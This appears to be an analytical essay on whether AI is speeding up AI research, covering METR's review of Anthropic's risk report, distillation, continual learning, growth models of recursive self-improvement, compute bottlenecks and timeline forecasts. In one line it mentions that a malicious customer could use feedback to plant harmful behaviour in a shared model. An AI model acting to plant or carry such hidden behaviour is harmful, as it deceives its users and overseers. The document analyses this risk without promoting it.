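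The exact figure matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the earlier pace, if AI is plausibly the cause. The company's public risk report in August described the acceleration as "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

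### How much faster the researchers would have to be

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) uses the doubling to estimate how large a speed-up in researchers' work would produce it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted material.

A model's capability depends on training compute and on how well its developers use that compute. If growth in compute supplied between a third and a half of earlier progress and continues at the old rate, methods have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before for the overall rate of progress to double. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because the doubling and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

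Finding better methods takes both researchers and experiments, and experiments need chips. In the simplest model, where researchers and experiments matter equally, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of the researchers' effective speed. Researchers must then work four times as fast to double the rate and nine times as fast to triple it. As the easier ideas run out, they must work even faster to maintain the new pace, so Cotra settles on roughly ten times.

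That is close to the twelvefold gain that some Anthropic staff now report informally. The match is not strong evidence, because self-reports have been unreliable before and other plausible assumptions could have given a fivefold or twentyfold gain. The calculation does show how staff productivity can rise a lot while the overall pace rises only modestly.

### An earlier acceleration, and another company's figures

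Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index of AI capabilities began rising 90% faster in April 2024. This roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which reason at length in writing before they answer, and with greater use of reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability, which the researchers attribute to reasoning models.

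A new training method can therefore produce an acceleration of this size. METR's baseline begins in March 2024, so it already includes most of the earlier jump, which can't explain the new one. But a new method could also have contributed to the jump in late 2025, when METR itself thinks other causes played a part. More years of data would help separate the explanations, since a single new method should produce a jump that levels off, while the speedup from AI assistance should keep growing as the models improve.

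Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that its own progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to greater compute and organisational investment.

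Weeks later, the head of the lab, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to rate AI's contribution much more highly. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports an interview in which he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities.

Both statements could be true. AI can do a large part of the work without raising the pace if each improvement takes more work than the last. More frequent releases don't imply a faster pace, as the example of Leader's six-month cycle showed. Still, an index is better evidence than a remark in an interview, and Google's index didn't show the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic. The two companies may really differ, or their indexes may measure different things.

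### Discoveries outside the companies

If AI were speeding up research everywhere, public records of discoveries should show it too. In its August 2026 note that quotes the AlphaEvolve announcement, METR plotted discoveries over time in several fields to check whether they started to arrive faster around January 2026.

Reported security flaws rose sharply. The software tool cURL had 36 by late June 2026, up from nine in all of 2025, and the encryption library OpenSSL had 39 by early August, up from six. Progress in mathematics seemed to have accelerated somewhat, though METR found this hard to measure. The mathematics assessment is already out of date. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a LessWrong post from early December, djbinder counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025.

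METR found no clear acceleration in seven records of how efficient algorithms have become. Two of these involve tasks fairly close to an AI developer's work. In the nanoGPT speedrun, participants try to train a small language model to a fixed quality as quickly as possible on the same hardware. Training time has fallen about 700-fold since 2019, but the five contributions credited to AI made up a fairly small share of that. In a similar contest with images, an AI system cut the record by about 23%, which was not unusual historically.

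This is hard to explain if AI is already doubling the rate of progress inside Anthropic. Companies may be keeping their best discoveries secret, and they may also be limiting what the public can do with their models. Anthropic, for example, made its Fable 5 model less useful for requests about developing frontier language models. People have also spent far more money on finding security flaws than on speedruns. METR doesn't choose between these explanations, and the records stop before the wave of results in the autumn.

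### How much comes from models teaching models

None of these measurements separates the effect of generated training data, AI-built environments or distillation from the effect of AI that writes code and runs experiments. METR saw internal data on reinforcement learning and on the compute for each type of training, which might help separate these effects, but the published assessment doesn't do so. Teaching between models could account for much or very little of AI's 80% share of the acceleration.

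Measurement is difficult partly because the categories overlap. GPT-5 wrote 1,000 applications for other agents to practise in, and a company that counted lines of code would record this as programming. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol supervised the training of a speculator, a small model that guesses a larger model's next tokens so that the larger one can check several at once. The improvements raised the system's efficiency at producing text by more than 15%, according to the OpenAI post that METR quotes. Developers usually train speculators to imitate the larger model, which is a form of distillation. But they did this before AI could supervise the training, so it isn't obvious how much of the gain came from the teaching and how much from the supervision.

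The agents that worked on weak supervision are a similar case. They shared findings as they worked, which might have contributed to their success, but Anthropic's account includes no result for agents that worked alone.

Teaching between models can also be important without causing any acceleration. Developers were already using distillation and synthetic data during METR's baseline period. If these methods shortened every development cycle by a fifth in 2025 and still do in 2026, they don't explain any difference in pace between the two years. Only wider use or better methods would cause acceleration. There has been some of both, as the spread of multi-teacher distillation suggests, but nobody has published the effect on a leading developer's overall pace.

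A direct test would compare matched training runs. A developer would train copies of one base model with and without generated data, AI-built environments and distillation from specialists. The developer would run all eight combinations because the methods may depend on one another. For example, good environments may make the specialists better teachers. Each run would get the same chips and staff. The developer would record the compute, working hours and days each run needed to reach a fixed score, then test the finished models on unfamiliar tasks to catch the hidden losses described earlier.

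A measurement would have to include the time and compute used to train the teachers. In an invented example, ordinary post-training takes 100 days and 100 units of compute. The developer instead trains four specialist teachers at the same time, each for 60 days and 30 units, and then distills them into one model in 10 days with 5 units. The total is 70 days and 125 units, which is 30 days faster but uses 25% more compute.

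| | Compute | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary post-training | 100 | 100 |
| Distillation step alone | 5 | 10 |
| Distillation and specialists | 125 | 70 |

Counting every step, the method uses 25% more compute and saves 30 days, although the last step alone uses 95% less compute and takes 90% less time. If the whole cycle used to take 200 days, it now takes 170, which is about 1.18 times as fast. If the company needed the teacher anyway, as Alibaba did, the teacher would add only the compute used to run it.

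Ma and colleagues compared ways to combine specialists using a design close to this one, but they did not record days or staff time, and they covered only combining skills.

Eight full runs of a leading model would be far too expensive. Smaller models would be affordable, but Anthropic's weak-supervision result suggests that findings on them may not hold at full size. A cheaper option than eight full runs is to start from one large pretrained model and vary only the post-training, where most of this teaching happens. Developers probably already run some such comparisons when they decide which data to keep. An evaluator with the access METR had could ask to see the results, though Anthropic might well redact them because they would show other developers which methods to copy.

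## Arguments about whether shared learning speeds up AI progress

Nobody has measured how much teaching between models speeds up AI development, so people who expect a large effect have to argue from other evidence. Patel made the best-known of these arguments in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). He imagines copies of one AI that do jobs throughout the economy, learn as they work, and can "amalgamate their learnings across all their copies". The AI would in effect learn every job in the world at once, and Patel thinks it could quickly become a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, even if nobody invented a better algorithm.

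For this to happen, the copies must learn lasting skills at work, and developers must be able to merge those skills into one model. The merged model must then be better at many jobs, including jobs done under conditions the copies did not encounter. The gains must also stay large as the number of copies grows.

### Learning on the job

Most models stop learning when their developers release them. Patel complained in 2025 that a language model could pick up his writing style within a session but lost it when the session ended. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn white-collar work on the job as easily as a person does. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave even odds of this happening by the end of 2028, because he expected AI to speed up the research it requires. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever shared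 Patel's view, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more optimistic.

In another reply to Patel, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said that current models are less reliable than people at telling whether they have done something well, and that they learn less from each attempt. He considers both to be differences of degree, which developers are already reducing.

A large group of agents may learn a skill quickly even if each agent learns inefficiently. In a comment on Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Kokotajlo supposes that AI needs 1,000 times as much data as a person to learn a skill but has tens of thousands of copies collecting it. With 20,000 copies, the group would gather the data in a twentieth of the time a person needs, so a skill that takes a person a year would take less than three weeks, plus training time.

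That training could require a lot of computation, though. Greenblatt estimates that a human brain performs the equivalent of about 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime and that the largest training runs would soon use 10²⁷, more than 3,000 times as many. If AI could learn as much as a person from the same experience and computation, developers would already have enough chips for vastly superhuman AI. He concludes that AI will need either more experience than people do or more computation to learn from each experience. If it needs more computation, a shortage of chips could make Patel's scenario much slower.

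Training people is expensive too. Mowshowitz points out in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* that many employees take years to become profitable, and doctors take longer. Training an AI for one job could cost far more than training one person and still be worth it, because every copy of the AI would have the training.

### Merging what the copies learn

Patel's December essay describes Beren Millidge's suggestion that specialised agents go out to work and bring what they learn back to a "hive mind" model, which would learn from all of them by distillation. Developers already do something similar with multi-teacher distillation, but the published experiments combine a handful of specialists, not thousands. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel accepts that pooling many separately updated models may be harder than updating one user's model, but he expects developers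 to solve this too.

The copies may not have to merge separate models, because they can all keep the same weights and send their trajectories to one learner, as in the actor systems described earlier. The company behind the coding tool Cursor has updated its model this way from users' sessions, as often as every five hours.

A shared model is also more efficient to run than separate ones. Chips work efficiently only when they process many requests with the same weights at once. Patel cites a rough estimate that a model like DeepSeek-V3 needs more than 2,400 simultaneous requests. A large company could send that many to a personalised model, but a single user's model might use over 100 times as much computation per answer. Small add-ons to shared weights would reduce this inefficiency if they could hold enough of what each user's agent had learned.

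Customers also have to agree to let the shared model learn from their work, and companies may not want to help train a model that their competitors use. Patel expects AI developers to offer them discounts or withhold the best models from those that refuse. A malicious customer could also use its feedback to try to plant harmful behaviour in the shared model. Checking for this would take time, like the checks on synthetic data described earlier.

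### What one copy's experience is worth to the others

Patel's account of why jobs are hard weakens his argument for merging. He describes a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that it would be easy to train a model to do this. Patel replies that every laboratory prepares its slides differently, and that most jobs involve hundreds of such local details. But if a worker's value comes from knowing those details, a copy in one laboratory has less to teach a copy in another.

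The copies could still learn something more general, such as how to pick up a new laboratory's habits quickly. The closest evidence is from the much simpler ShareMem agents, which gained from sharing only where they had gaps in their own experience.

Patel also doubts that returns would hold up as the number of copies grows. He expects the first 1,000 AI consultants to learn a great deal, the next 1,000 to learn less, and the millionth to see little that the other 999,999 missed. He suggests that the result may be a power law, in which every tenfold increase in copies brings the same proportional improvement. (The critical batch size sets a similar limit within a single training run.)

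Suppose each tenfold increase halves the share of tasks the model gets wrong:

| Copies at work | Tasks the model gets wrong |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 16% |
| 10,000 | 8% |
| 100,000 | 4% |
| 1,000,000 | 2% |

The first halving takes 9,000 more copies and the last takes 900,000 more. This could still transform the economy, but progress would be steady only if the number of copies kept multiplying.

Better models might attract the extra work themselves. In August 2026 Patel predicted that the returns to being ahead will accelerate, because the best model gets the most users and therefore the most feedback. In the example above, 1% more experience reduces errors by about 0.3%. If a 1% reduction in errors attracted 2% more work, each round's gain would be 0.6 times the last, and improvement would level off. For the gains to grow, a 1% reduction in errors would have to increase work by more than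 3.3%, and eventually there would be no more work to attract.

In December, Patel argued that rivals would quickly copy any partial solution to continual learning. By August he thought continual learning would give leading companies a lasting advantage, because customers who switched would lose an assistant with months of experience. Both could be true, since a rival can copy a method much more easily than the experience gathered with it. He also expects continual learning to lead developers to release models sooner. Anthropic used Mythos internally for about four months before selling it, and with continual learning, waiting that long would have meant giving up four months of customers' feedback.

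### A million weeks of work

Copies could also help train the next model even if they don't retain what they learn. If a million copies each work for a week, together they gather about 19,000 years of experience. The developer can select the most useful parts and train a successor on them a month later. Human knowledge grew in a similar way, with each generation teaching the next and giving it a better start.

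Critics object that selecting good examples from past work is different from forming new concepts. Mathematicians created new fields without software to tell them whether they were right. A model that tried to do the same would make some mistakes. Its successor would learn those mistakes with more confidence, and successive models could get worse.

The quantity of work alone does not guarantee improvement. A model that trains on its own unselected text, sampled with its normal probabilities, learns to predict each token with the probabilities it already assigns, so on average the training changes nothing. Any improvement has to come from extra information, such as a failed test, a customer's correction or an experimental result, or from a model's ability to recognise good answers more reliably than it produces them.

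Supporters of the generational argument reply that agents doing real jobs receive this kind of information all the time. They would train the successor only on finished work that had passed some check, and leave out most of the reasoning behind it. This answers the worry about unselected text, but it is a weaker answer for jobs such as business strategy, where results take years to arrive and have many causes.

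The many mathematical results that AI systems produced in 2026 weaken the claim that these systems can only rearrange what they have read. But mathematics can be checked more exactly than most subjects, and solving a known problem is different from inventing a new field.

### When a feedback loop accelerates

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give a condition for loops like these to accelerate. They start from a 1995 growth model by the economist Charles Jones. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a developer needs half the computation to train a model to the same level. Let R be research effort, which includes people, AI researchers and experiments. A simple version of the model is

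dA/dt = Rᵖ × A¹⁻ʰ

The left side is the speed at which efficiency improves, p is the payoff to extra effort, and h measures how much harder ideas become to find. Dividing by A gives the growth rate:

g = Rᵖ / Aʰ

If h is positive, growth slows as A rises unless research effort rises too. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, researchers have had to keep increasing their efforts to maintain steady progress.

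AI can provide the extra effort. Suppose that a 1% rise in A makes AI capable enough to raise R by s%. Then R is proportional to Aˢ, and the growth rate is proportional to

Aᵖˢ⁻ʰ

Growth accelerates if ps is greater than h, stays constant if they are equal, and slows if ps is smaller. For example, if p and h are both 0.5, a tenfold rise in efficiency reduces the growth rate by 37% when s is 0.6 and increases it by 26% when s is 1.2. People and chips stay fixed in both cases, so the loop causes the changes in growth rate.

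Cunningham and colleagues first estimate p/h to see which case is closer to reality. When growth is steady, this ratio equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of research effort. Both seem to have roughly tripled each year, so the team sets p/h to 1. They also estimate that multiplying efficiency by about 2.7 adds 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For the loop to accelerate, each added point must therefore raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

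The actual figure was probably lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic staff reported a fourfold productivity gain over a similar period. Even if the staff's estimate is right, that is only 9% per point. If experiments matter as much as researchers, as in Cotra's simplest model, a fourfold productivity gain only doubles research effort, and the figure falls to about 4%.

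The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list another estimate, in which algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still triples, the threshold drops to about 7%, so 9% would be enough. Each new point probably also adds more to research than earlier points did. In a note for METR, two of the paper's nine authors write that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

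### Where teaching between models fits in

Reducing the computation needed for training raises A. If distillation halves the computation for one stage of training, the developer gets a better model from the same chips, and that model helps with research. But a one-time reduction doesn't change p, h or s, so it doesn't make the loop more likely to accelerate.

Teaching could also produce better AI researchers, which would raise s. Agents might practise on artificial research problems, learn from each other's failed experiments, or become small enough for a company to run many more of them. Cunningham and colleagues estimate this effect by assuming that companies divide their research budgets efficiently. One point on the index then raises research effort by 0.15 to 0.3 times the share of the budget spent on running AI. For that increase to reach 15%, companies would have to spend at least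 half of their research budgets on running AI. The actual share is unknown and probably still low, but OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

If methods spread faster, agents spend less effort repeating each other's work, which would raise p. The group that shared its tools and logs while searching for better coding frameworks is a small example. As described earlier, though, too much sharing can lead agents to try the same ideas, and sharing between companies mostly helps followers.

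Patel describes a separate loop, in which capable models do more work, the work produces data, and the data improves the models. This loop can run with A fixed, so his argument doesn't require new algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues add it to the other loops, so several loops that are too weak on their own could accelerate together. The research loop is at 9% per point against a threshold of 15%, or about 0.6 of the required strength. Data and the chips bought with revenue would have to supply the other 0.4. These loops are slower, and nobody has good estimates of their strength.

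An acceleration could also stop early if AI can improve only some parts of training, just as speeding up one stage of a development cycle shortens the whole cycle by a limited amount. Progress might speed up in coding and mathematics, where programs can check the results, but stay slow in jobs where success is harder to judge.

### Whether chips hold back AI researchers

A company with a million AI researchers still has to test their ideas, and the tests need chips. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily researchers can replace experimental computing power. In this example, the computing power stays the same, and researchers and computing power start out equally important:

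| Number of researchers, compared with now | Research effort if σ = 0.5 | If σ = 1 | If σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 4.3 times |
| 100 times | 2.0 times | 10 times | 30 times |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 times | 32 times | 266 times |

If σ, the elasticity of substitution between computing power and research labor, is below 1, a fixed supply of chips limits research progress, however many AI researchers there are and however well they share what they learn. If σ is above 1, careful planning and small experiments can make up for a shortage of chips.

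Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from how far OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek moved from researchers towards chips between 2014 and 2024, as researchers became more expensive relative to computation. Their main estimate was 2.58, which suggests that chips won't be much of a bottleneck. When they counted experiments close to the size of the largest models instead of raw computation, the estimate was −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that researchers can't replace experiments at all.

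The estimates differ because computation became cheaper while frontier experiments became more expensive. If computation falls to a tenth of its price but the largest models need 100 times as much of it, a full-sized experiment becomes ten times as expensive. All four companies shifted their spending towards computing. If the relevant price is that of computation, which fell, they were using computing to replace researchers. If it is the cost of a frontier experiment, which rose, they apparently needed experiments too much to cut back.

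Neither estimate is solid. The data covers only 27 company-years, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research used a third as much computing power as training in every company and year. The second estimate therefore treats the number of frontier experiments as constant, although that number is one of the main things it is supposed to explain. The first estimate changed from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculated the price of computation differently. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, even though the estimate fell below 1.

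The answer probably depends on how well small experiments predict what will work in large models. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithmic progress has been about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale and 1.5-fold at small scale. Some improvements evidently help only large models, which makes the compute bottleneck more plausible. Teaching can reduce the compute that experiments need, for instance by starting a new agent with an old one's skills. But in Whitfill and Wu's model, a fixed reduction like this doesn't change whether progress explodes, because the reduction would have to keep growing to have that effect.

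### Many agents instead of one mind

Patel's copies contribute to a single model, whereas Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, expect the next leap to come from large societies of different agents and people. They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of organising minds. Language let each generation build on what the last had learned, and writing and bureaucracy let institutions do what no single member could. A Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without understanding the economy that depended on them.

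AI agents could organise themselves more flexibly than people. An agent with a difficult problem can copy itself, give each copy a different part, and combine the results. Evans and colleagues argue that such groups will need institutions with defined roles, just as a court has a judge and lawyers regardless of who fills those roles. They also cite their own finding that reasoning models do better on hard problems when they simulate debates between viewpoints.

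This account gives a good reason not to merge everything, since agents that have all learned the same things are more likely to make the same mistakes. But it has much less bearing on speed. Evans and colleagues give no growth rate and say the intelligence explosion is "already here", so their argument could be right whether or not frontier progress accelerates. Human institutions took thousands of years to develop. Agents could probably test new ones much faster, but they would still need a way to tell which ones worked.

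### What forecasters expect

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published the AI Futures Project's latest forecasts, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, on November 10. They expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. By this they mean, roughly, AI researchers good enough that an AI company would rather rely entirely on them than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, who had previously expected this soonest, had given even odds of it happening before 2029.

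Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, compares Kokotajlo's views with those of the researcher Ege Erdil. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates, from a poll in April and May. (Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions.)

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
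|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 | 35–65% |
| Kokotajlo | An intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 | Over 50% |
| Erdil | The same | About 20% |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| Experts in the institute's poll | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2050, if it happens this century |
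| Superforecasters in the same poll | The same | Median of 2047, if it happens this century |

These forecasts conflict less than their dates suggest, because AI could take over AI research long before it outperforms the best lawyers, managers and teachers. The institute also ran its poll before METR's assessment of Anthropic and the autumn's results in mathematics, and some participants would probably give earlier dates now. But a gap of about 20 years is hard to explain unless the forecasters also disagree about how quickly automated research would lead to AI that outperforms the best people in other fields.

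The AI Futures forecast relies heavily on METR's estimates for Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues calculate from them that AI has made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which puts it five months ahead of their earlier scenario, *AI 2027*. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes the group's August forecast, which used the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, AI companies' revenue, and how much AI speeds up programmers. For the programmer speedup, the group subtracts 1 and estimates how long the remainder takes to double, so a speedup of 1.5 would become 2 after one doubling and 3 after the next.

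Teaching between agents can affect all of these measurements, but none of them isolates its effect. The forecast would be the same if the acceleration came entirely from AI that writes code. The poll's medians can't separate the effect either, since participants may have chosen dates for different reasons.

Patel also now expects superintelligence earlier than he used to, by 2030, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Quickly, There's No Time*. Mowshowitz lists Patel's new forecast among the reactions to METR's assessment, which didn't test whether copies of a model could pool what they learned at work.
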